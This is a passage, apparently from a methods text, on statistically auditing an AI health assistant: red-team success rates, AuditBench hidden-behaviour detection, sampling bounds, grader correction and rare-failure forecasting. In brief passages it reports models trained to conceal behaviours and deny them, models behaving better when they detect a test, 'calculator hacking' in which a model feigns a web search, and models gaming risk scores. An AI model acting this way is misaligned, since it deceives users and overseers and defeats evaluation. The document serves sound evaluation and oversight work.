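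The attack success rate is 80% in the tester's campaign and 20% over all 200 prompts. An auditor who applied the 20% to the key conversations would estimate 1,000 severe failures, but the clinicians who read those conversations found 15. The 80% is no better as a measure of the assistant, because the tester's rate would have been 1 in 11, or 9%, for the same weakness if she had stopped at her first failure.

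The 40 failures are therefore closer to one discovery than to 40 separate ones. The count of known failures also excludes them, because no member of the public received those responses.

Automated search software has the same property. *CART* (2026) presents a program that starts from fixed test cases and adapts them according to the results. It usually produced a higher failure rate than replaying the same cases unchanged. The program used most of its tests on two kinds of failure that kept yielding new variants. It ran fewer tests for a third kind, in which the model reveals its identity, although those tests had the highest failure rate. Dividing the same number of tests differently would have changed the overall rate.

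Even without any skill, a tester can raise the success rate of an attack by repeating the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The original researchers had collected 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and picked the one most likely to count as a success, but had collected only one response per prompt for the second. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the first experiment on two models, the success rate for a single response was about 20% under most settings. In another rerun, they used no attack and collected 50 responses to each plain request, at a setting that made the responses very random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

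The results also depend on how testers define success. In one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, the same researchers found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the set's section on political activities would lead to a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. For the health assistant, the testers should use the same written definition of a severe failure as the clinicians who read the log. Otherwise, the testers may count failures that the clinicians would not.

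### One success against many unsuccessful attempts

If the failure is real, the fourth campaign proves that the assistant can recommend a dangerous dose to a child's parent. The three campaigns that found no failures don't weaken that proof.

A failure found in a long search needs careful checking, because the judge has had many chances to make a mistake. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, it has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 200 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that searches which generate many candidates accumulate these false positives, so an attack with a high success rate may only be exploiting the judge's errors. Clinicians should therefore read the responses, and someone other than the tester should repeat the conversation in a fresh session.

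*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from a security vendor's research group, calculates how much a reproduced failure raises the odds that the system can fail that way. If the whole procedure, including the repeat, has a 5% chance of reporting a failure that isn't there, a reproduced failure multiplies those odds by 20 (1 divided by 0.05). At a 1% chance of a false report, the multiplier is 100.

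A search that finds no problem is much weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to identify risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, show how much searchers can differ. They had 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attack the same shopping assistant in two 12-minute sessions. When the students worked alone, 11 of their 248 prompts succeeded. When AI agents suggested attacks and flagged possible failures, 51 of 310 did. The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But 35 of the 71 found nothing in either session, so a company that had hired one of them would have received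 a clean report on a product that the other 36 broke.

The 150 prompts of the three empty campaigns can't by themselves put an upper bound on the failure rate in service, because testers chose them rather than sampling them at random. Kaur points out that the assistant might fail in an area that takes up almost none of the test prompts and nearly all of real use. To state a bound, the auditor would need some other argument that links results on the test prompts to failures in service.

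### Weighing a campaign that finds nothing

An unsuccessful campaign can still be evidence. How much depends on two probabilities. Kaur calls the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system q₁, and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one q₀. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the evidence in favour of the system, in bits, is

n × |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

One bit doubles the odds that the system is acceptable, two bits quadruple them, and so on.

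A campaign with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1 finds nothing 10% of the time against an unsafe system and 90% of the time against an acceptable one. An empty result is therefore nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, which amounts to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence. An auditor who began at even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 fixed test prompts to get the same amount of evidence if an unsafe system failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

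If q₁ stays at 0.9 but q₀ rises to 0.85, the campaign is just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but it breaks most acceptable ones too. An empty result is then only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one (15% against 10%). Five empty campaigns together carry 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. If q₀ were also 0.9, empty campaigns would carry no information, however many were run. Kaur therefore argues against reporting an attack success rate alone, since it describes q₁ at best and leaves out q₀.

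The formula does not show how unusual the second case is. If even an acceptable system yields to 85% of campaigns, five unsuccessful campaigns in a row would occur in about one in 13,000 audits. An auditor who saw that result should suspect that the testers had performed poorly, or that the two rates were wrong, before drawing any conclusion about the system. Kaur chose all these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real procedure.

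Each campaign counts as one trial in the formula. The 50 prompts in a campaign are not independent, because the tester writes each one in light of the answers so far. If she starts with the wrong idea of where the weakness lies, all 50 may miss it for the same reason. An auditor who put 50 prompts into the formula at 0.9 and 0.1 would claim 158 bits from one campaign, which is practically certainty. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. A campaign counts as a separate trial only if it starts over with a different tester or random seed and uses no information from earlier campaigns. If the health assistant's four testers compared notes each evening, the auditor has fewer than four trials.

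The auditor also has to define "acceptable", which is difficult for the health assistant because its criterion allows 500 severe failures in 1,000,000 conversations. An assistant that meets this criterion may still have weaknesses, and a good tester will often find one. So q₀ is probably high, and a campaign that finds nothing is weak evidence about whether the assistant meets the criterion. The formula works better for a narrower claim, such as that the assistant never recommends a dangerous dose to a parent. An acceptable system then has no such failure to find, and q₀ falls to the rate of false alarms.

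### Measuring how good the search is

To measure q₁, someone has to run the campaign against a system that they already know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a *positive control*. When a campaign against an unfamiliar system finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the tester missed a problem or there was none to find, but with a positive control the auditor knows that the tester missed one. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

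*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an AI investigator could identify a behaviour deliberately hidden in a language model. The researchers trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained each version not to admit it. They ran the investigator 16 times on every version. In each run, it questioned the version and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts.

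These rates are far below Kaur's illustrative 0.9. The last column of the table applies Kaur's formula to them, assuming that q₀ is zero, which is the most favourable assumption.

| Investigator and hidden behaviour | Successful runs (q₁) | Most evidence from one empty run |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 0.63 bits |
| Best tool, all 14 behaviours | 58.0% | 1.25 bits |
| Chat only, behaviour about animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 4.00 bits |
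| Chat only, deferring to users | 17 of 64 | 0.45 bits |

The last two rows show that an average can overstate the evidence from empty runs. Five empty runs give 3.2 bits at the average rate for chat, but only 2.2 bits if the hidden fault is of the kind this investigator usually misses, and the auditor of a real system doesn't know which kind it is.

The success rate also depends on how the fault got into the system. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. On versions that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. Rates in a real audit would probably be lower still, because somebody would have to check all ten guesses, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues could mark them against a known answer.

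Positive controls need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed an unmodified model's by at least 20 percentage points at the low end of the confidence interval. Only seven passed. If a tester finds nothing in one of the other six, the control may be at fault rather than the test.

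For the health assistant, a suitable control might be an earlier version with dosing failures documented in the complaints file. It would have to resemble the current version fairly closely. Even then, the measured q₁ will be too high if the current version behaves better whenever it detects a test. Finding q₀ is harder because it requires a system that the auditor already knows to be acceptable. Kaur advises using the highest plausible value, which can only understate the evidence.

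The four campaigns give some evidence about q₁. All four looked for failures in the same subjects, and the fourth found one, so the other three missed it. If each campaign had a 90% chance of success, three or more of the four would have missed it less than 0.4% of the time. The true chance is almost certainly lower, though one success in four is compatible with anything from about 1% to 81%. If the auditor had stopped after the third campaign and assumed 0.9 and 0.1, the formula would have given 9.5 bits, or odds of 729 to 1 in the assistant's favour, even though the weakness was present.

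### Choosing each case in light of the last

Kaur's formula reduces a whole campaign to one result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses every case in the search. It remains valid even though the auditor picks each case after seeing the earlier results and can stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because an auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually reject even a good system.

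They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. They then test two opposed hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means the system has one. The *auditor's null* is that this auditor's search method will have settled on a failure mode by the end of a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means only that the system has passed this particular audit, not that it has no failure mode.

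The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1, names a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system does worse there than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct answers and the auditor bets on 60%. A correct answer multiplies the money by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. If the system is right 85% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, and if it is right more often, the auditor loses money on average. So if the system meets the threshold in every subgroup, the auditor can't expect a profit, whichever subgroups they choose and whenever they stop. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who gets there can reject the hypothesis that the system meets the threshold in every subgroup at the usual 5% level. With these bets, five wrong answers in ten cases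 would be enough to reach £20.

In the version that worked best, the auditor also adjusts the 60% along the way and spreads the stake over possible starting points, so a slow beginning does less damage.

Passing the audit takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null hypothesis before the budget runs out, because an auditor who learns from every case might find the failing subgroup on the next one. Bets that the system does better than the threshold begin only after the budget runs out.

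Zhou and colleagues first tested a simulated system that was weak in chemistry, using 448 difficult science questions. In the worst version, it got only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right, against a threshold of 85%. They repeated each setting 100 times, with at most 250 cases per audit. An auditor who already knew about the chemistry problem could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. They also tested an adaptive auditor, a program that retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the system was weakest. It needed more cases, but still found the fault much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, because the system had passed those audits, but worry that people will read them as proof of robustness.

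The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model gave one answer per note in each of 28 categories, or 2,268 answers in total. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the threshold of 83%, but 11 categories fell below the threshold, the worst at 58%. The adaptive auditor didn't have these figures, but it learned to draw most of its cases from the weak categories.

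The small numbers of cases are encouraging, but they come from systems that fail often. Severe failures occur in 15 of the health assistant's 5,000 key conversations, or 1 in 333, so an auditor who drew from them at random would usually read hundreds before seeing one. The 5% minimum is also a problem because the key conversations are only 0.5% of the log. The assistant could fail in every one of them and, if it did well elsewhere, still have no failure mode by this definition at a threshold of 85%. The auditor would have to treat the 5,000 key conversations as the whole population, which would make the minimum 250 conversations.

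The four campaigns don't fit the test very well either, because the testers wrote their prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a situation Zhou and colleagues discuss. A failure mode found in invented cases is real, but it may be rarer in practice than the 5% minimum. If the testers find no failures, that result applies only to the mix of cases they invented.

A pass is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed to converge on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Even then, Zhou and colleagues' proof holds only as the budget grows without limit. They leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work. Without such a measurement, perhaps against a positive control, the auditor of the health assistant can conclude little more from three empty campaigns than that they found nothing.

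## Sampling the remaining cases

Clinicians cannot read all 995,000 conversations in the remainder, and some may still contain severe failures. The auditor therefore draws a random sample and uses it to estimate an upper limit on the number of failures in the remainder.

### Drawing and reading the sample

The auditor needs a complete list of the remaining conversations, and so must first explain any gap between the log and the server's count of sessions. A computer numbers the conversations from 1 to 995,000 and picks, say, 3,000 numbers at random. The auditor records the random seed, the number that starts the generator, so that anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped out an unfavorable conversation. Financial auditors may select items haphazardly, but an AI auditor should select at random, since this is easy with a numbered log. If the developer can't produce a selected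 conversation, the auditor should count it as a failure, as a financial auditor counts an invoice without paperwork as misstated.

The auditor has to settle the definition of a failure before anyone starts reading responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful responses, the medium one adds responses that were not refusals, and the broad one adds gibberish. Reporting several definitions is a good way to show how much the result depends on the choice, provided that the auditor has said beforehand which one decides the result. In a sample of 3,000, each borderline response that the auditor counts as a failure adds about 332 to the number of failures projected for the remainder.

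The clinicians should also read blind. A reader who knows that these are the leftover, low-risk conversations will expect to find nothing, especially after 2,000 harmless ones in a row. The auditor can mix in key conversations and known failures so that readers can't tell which group a conversation came from, and should hide any automated grader's verdict.

### What a sample without failures proves

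Suppose the clinicians read the 3,000 conversations and find no severe failures. A sample this size could easily miss a few hundred failures among 995,000 conversations, even though the obvious estimate for the remainder is zero.

If the true failure rate is p, a randomly chosen conversation has a probability of 1 − p of being free of failure, and n of them are all free of failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

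(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 3,000 conversations, this gives 0.0998%, or about 993 failures in the remainder. If the true number were higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would contain no failures.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound simplifies to about 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 conversations, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or 995 failures.

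The same equation gives the sample size. The table shows Kaur's calculations of how many cases the auditor needs for the chance of a clean sample to fall below 5%.

| True failure rate | Failures among 995,000 | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 995 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 29,956 |

Testing for a rate ten times lower requires a sample ten times larger. The size of the log hardly matters, since a sample of 3,000 cases in which no problems were found gives almost the same bound on the rate whether it comes from one million conversations or ten million.

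A bound of 993 failures is too high when the audit's criterion allows 500. The clinicians have already counted 15 failures among the key conversations, so the bound for the remainder has to be below 485. This requires a sample of about 6,150 cases with no failures. With 6,200, the upper bound is 0.0483%, or about 481 failures.

This plan can often fail an assistant that meets the criterion. If the remainder contained only 100 severe failures, far fewer than the criterion allows, a sample of 6,200 would still have a 46% chance of including at least one. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 761, which is too high for the auditor to conclude that the assistant meets the criterion. A sample of about 9,750 could include one failure and still give a bound below 485, so the same assistant would pass about 74% of the time instead of 54%. The auditor has to choose between these plans before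 reading the sample. An auditor who plans for 6,200 and continues to 9,750 only after seeing a failure gives the assistant two chances to pass, which raises the risk of passing an assistant that doesn't meet the criterion above 5%.

### Failures that reviewers miss

The limit of 481 holds only if the clinicians notice every severe failure in the cases they review. If they catch only 80%, 481 is the limit on the severe failures they would have noticed, and the limit on all severe failures is 481 divided by 0.8, or about 601. To bring that limit back down to 481, the auditor would need a sample of 7,750.

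The known failures mixed into the sample provide an estimate of the share of failures the clinicians catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the bound would be about 725. Even this may be optimistic, because somebody has already noticed the known failures, and unnoticed ones may be harder to catch.

### Cases that come in groups

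Clinicians could read ten conversations from each of 620 users faster than one from each of 6,200 users, because they would need to learn each user's situation only once. But if the assistant gets a user's illness wrong in one conversation, it will probably do so in that user's other conversations, so ten conversations from one user provide less information than ten from different users.

Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per group and ρ measures how alike the cases in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 6,200 conversations give about as much information as 3,260 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 481 to about 913. If ρ were 1, the auditor would in effect have read only 620 cases, and the bound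 would be about 4,800.

An auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample without failures, because there are no failures that could cluster. The auditor has to take ρ from other data or assume a high value. Kaur also warns that putting the reduced sample size into the formula for a sample without failures is only a rough approximation. It is better to directly model how the failure rate varies between groups, for example with a beta-binomial model.

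Drawing single conversations at random from the whole log avoids the problem, even if a few users account for most of the failures. The problem returns when testers send the same prompt several times. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card gives the result by prompt. The 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% therefore applies to the rate per prompt, and the rate per response can't be worked out from the card.

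### Why a benchmark can't replace the sample

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, and running one is much cheaper than paying clinicians to read a log. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, but the bound applies only to prompts like those in AdvBench.

Real questions are quite different from benchmark prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Based on shared words, benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Comparing meaning with a neural network gave almost the same result, 0.19 against 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't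 solve the problem.

The real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so, as Kaur acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match the prompts of people who deliberately attack a chatbot. The match could be good, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check it against. Ordinary use is the right comparison for the health assistant's remainder, which consists mostly of routine questions.

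A distance between prompts doesn't show how wrong the estimated failure rate would be. The best evidence on that comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic. One of the tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 failed on 4.7% of the test's self-harm prompts, more than 900 times the rate in real traffic, which was 5 per 100,000 responses. The test recorded no extremism failures for either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but the rate in real traffic rose more than fivefold between the two models, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

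A test like this may not even show whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a failure had changed by at least half from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven, about as often as chance would. So prompts need to be selected at random even when they come from real users, as OpenAI says they do in many of its traditional evaluations.

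### Reading old responses or generating new ones

A sample from the log covers only the versions of the assistant that produced the logged responses. If the developer plans to release a new version next month, the auditor can send the logged prompts to that version and have clinicians read the new responses.

In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers wrote about building evaluations from production traffic, and Williams and colleagues tested the idea on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut a conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader checks the response for known kinds of failure. After the model's release, they run the same grader on real traffic and compare the failure rates.

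This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases above. Across 60 comparisons of predicted and actual rates, most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming the new model would fail as often as the previous one. It did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is when a forecast matters most.

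The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as how the model's tools respond. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If a rerun of the health assistant's prompts underestimated failures by the same factor of 21, there could be about 10,000 failures despite a bound of 481, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

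The same AI grader produced both the predicted and the "actual" rates. If it misses a kind of failure, that failure is left out of both rates, and the prediction looks accurate. Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and calculated that they could detect any that occurred in at least 0.003% of responses. That figure assumes that their search never misses a kind that appears ten or more times in a sample of about 700,000. Their evidence for this assumption is one fairly common behaviour, which the search would have caught before release.

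The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A health assistant's users may well use a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom, or attach a photograph of a rash. A conclusion drawn from such a sample wouldn't cover those conversations.

Real prompts have a clear advantage over invented ones because the model is less likely to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. Reruns of real prompts produced rates close to those of real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check that compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in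 deployment, but cautions that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Reading the log mostly avoids the problem of the model recognising a test, because the assistant gave those responses before anyone chose them for an audit.

Rerunning the health assistant's prompts would raise another problem, because each case is a whole conversation and a rerun replaces only one response. If the new version asks a different follow-up question, the user's next logged message no longer makes sense. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were not looking for advice that goes wrong over a long conversation.

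Auditors without access to a developer's logs can use public ones. OpenAI reran about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 on five of its recent models. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat prompts for three of their models, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private traffic. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for such old data, but nobody has shown that WildChat would work as well for another company's models or for a specialist product like the health assistant.

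### When a machine can read every case

An AI grader could read all 995,000 conversations overnight. This would remove sampling risk but not the grader's own mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good responses, it would report nearly 10,000 failures that didn't happen.

Treating the grader's verdicts as the truth produces unreliable confidence intervals. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the confidence interval from uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time and found that uncorrected intervals contained the true rate far less often than they should, while corrected intervals came close to their stated confidence level.

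To make the correction, the auditor has clinicians read a random sample and compares their verdicts with the grader's. Each verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

estimated failure rate = machine rate in all cases + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) in the sample

Suppose the grader flags 2,000 of the 995,000 conversations, a rate of 0.201%. It flags 12 in the sample of 6,200, and the clinicians find that all 12 are false alarms and that the sample contains no failures. The average difference is −12/6,200, or −0.194%. The corrected rate is 0.0075%, or about 74 failures. If the sample had included 13 false alarms instead of 12, the estimate would have been −86 failures.

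The usual confidence interval is based on how much the differences vary within the sample. In this example it is about 1,090 failures either way, which is too wide to be useful but not misleading. With a better grader, the interval can be misleadingly narrow, which is more dangerous. Suppose the grader flags only 100 conversations in the whole remainder, and none of them is in the sample. If the clinicians find no failures in the sample either, all 6,200 differences are zero. The estimate is then 100 failures, with a confidence interval from 100 to 100.

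That interval is wrong because the sample contains no failures that the grader missed, which are the errors that matter most. If the grader had missed 300, a sample of 6,200 would still contain none about 15% of the time. Two studies of related methods report similar problems. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine predictions to choose which cases people should label, found that its intervals contained the true value far too rarely on a dataset of rare events. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) warns that a common type of interval may become unstable when the sample is small and positive cases are rare.

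When the sample contains no failures, the auditor should go back to the exact bound. It uses only the clinicians' verdicts, so it is still 481 even though the grader has read the whole log. The grader is still worth running, because clinicians can read the 100 conversations it flagged and confirm any real failures among them. It can also reduce the number of cases clinicians need to read if the auditor uses its scores to sample suspicious conversations more often, with known selection probabilities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this kind for content on online platforms, in which a language model labels the sampled items and people provide reference labels for checking it.

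### Failures too rare to sample

Some criteria allow far fewer than 500 failures in a million conversations. If the remainder contained only five severe failures, the clinicians would have to read about 45% of it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Kaur argues that, for harms that are rare enough, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Auditors could measure how close the system comes to failing, for example by asking it the same question many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

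Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts rarer than any in the test.

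Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another quarter for each further factor of ten. An auditor would then forecast a probability of about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 2% for the riskiest in a deployment of 100,000, which is 100 times larger than the test.

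Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used as few as 100 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this takes little compute, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

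The health assistant's criterion limits the number of failures, so the total matters more than the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every prompt once. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. With errors that large, an auditor can't tell 50 failures from 1,000. A developer could still use such a forecast as an early warning that a harm nobody has seen in testing will probably appear in service.

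The method also requires test prompts to come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. A random sample from the log meets this condition much better than a benchmark does, but it may still miss a rare kind of prompt. If 50 of the 995,000 conversations concern one unusual drug combination, a random sample of 6,200 has about a 73% chance of containing none of them. In that case, even a line that fits the sample well describes only the other conversations.

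Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, for all eleven models they tried. They show that random noise tends to make these forecasts too high, while a rare kind of prompt missing from the test makes them too low. If the true relationship is curved, the error can go either way.

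Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the line fits. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A developer could do this, but an outside auditor usually can't retrain the system. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Most elicitation probabilities are too small to estimate from a few responses. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that results from a fixed number of runs per prompt can't in general determine what would happen over more runs, no matter how many prompts the tester adds. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary repeated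 sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

The best way to check any method's forecast is to count real failures at a rate low enough to test it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this down to 8 failures in 100,000 runs. For failures too rare to count this way, the auditor has to trust that the trend continues. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the imbalance.

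## Choosing every case with a known probability

An auditor can sample suspicious conversations more often than others and correct for the imbalance afterwards, as long as each conversation's chance of selection was known before the draw. Under the health assistant's current plan, clinicians read every conversation that scores above the classifier's threshold, but one that scores just below it has only about a 1 in 160 chance of selection (6,200 out of 995,000). Such a big drop is hard to justify when conversations just above and just below the threshold may be almost equally risky. Instead of drawing a sharp line between key items and the remainder, the auditor could give every conversation a selection probability that rises with its estimated risk.

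### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

To make the correction, the auditor divides each failure found by the probability of selecting that conversation:

estimated number of failures = sum of (1 / selection probability) over the failures found

Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after the two people who published it in 1952. A failure in a case chosen with probability 0.5 counts as 2, because on average the sample leaves out one such failure for each one it includes. A failure in a case chosen with probability 0.01 counts as 100.

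Suppose a log contains 10 severe failures in risky conversations, each with a selection probability of 0.5, and 100 more in routine conversations, each with a probability of 0.01. The auditor can expect to find five of the risky ones and one of the routine ones. Weighting each by the inverse of its selection probability gives an estimate of 5 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 110, the true total. Without weights, the auditor would see that five of the six failures found were in risky conversations and conclude that routine ones were nearly safe, although they contain most of the failures.

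The estimate is correct on average over many draws, but the auditor makes only one. There is a 37% chance that the draw includes none of the 100 routine failures, in which case the estimate is about 10. If it includes two, the estimate is about 210. Poor risk scores don't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for the selection probabilities, but poor scores can make the estimate vary widely from draw to draw. Every conversation also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for failures that the auditor could never have drawn.

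Testing key items in full and randomly sampling the rest is the special case with only two selection probabilities. Each of the 15 failures among the health assistant's key conversations counts as 1, and any failure in the sample of 6,200 counts as about 160.

### How key items emerge from monetary unit sampling

Financial auditors already use unequal probabilities in monetary unit sampling, which gives every pound an equal chance of selection and so gives a large invoice a higher chance than a small one. The FRC describes a way to do this with a fixed sampling interval. If the auditor of the £10 million of receivables wants 200 selections, the interval is £50,000. The auditor lists the invoices, picks a random pound among the first 50,000, takes every 50,000th pound after it, and examines the invoices that contain those pounds.

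An invoice for £25,000 takes up half an interval, so its selection probability is 0.5. An invoice for £50,000 or more can't fit between two selections, so the auditor is certain to examine it. If all twelve large invoices are above that size, about 120 of the 200 selections fall on them and about 80 on the remainder. The size of the interval determines which invoices are key, so the auditor doesn't have to decide. With more selections, the interval shrinks and more invoices are certain to be examined.

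| Recorded amount | Selection probability | Weight | Most overstatement one invoice can add to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | 1 | 1 | £500,000 |
| £25,000 | 0.5 | 2 | £50,000 |
| £500 | 0.01 | 100 | £50,000 |

A small invoice has a large weight but a small amount, so no invoice smaller than the interval can add more than £50,000 to the estimate. Conversations have no such limit, because a severe failure counts as one failure whether the classifier rated the conversation risky or harmless. A single failure in a conversation selected with probability 0.001 would add 1,000 to the estimate, twice the tolerable count. An auditor who uses risk scores in place of amounts should set a minimum selection probability to limit the weights.

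### The Internal Revenue Service study

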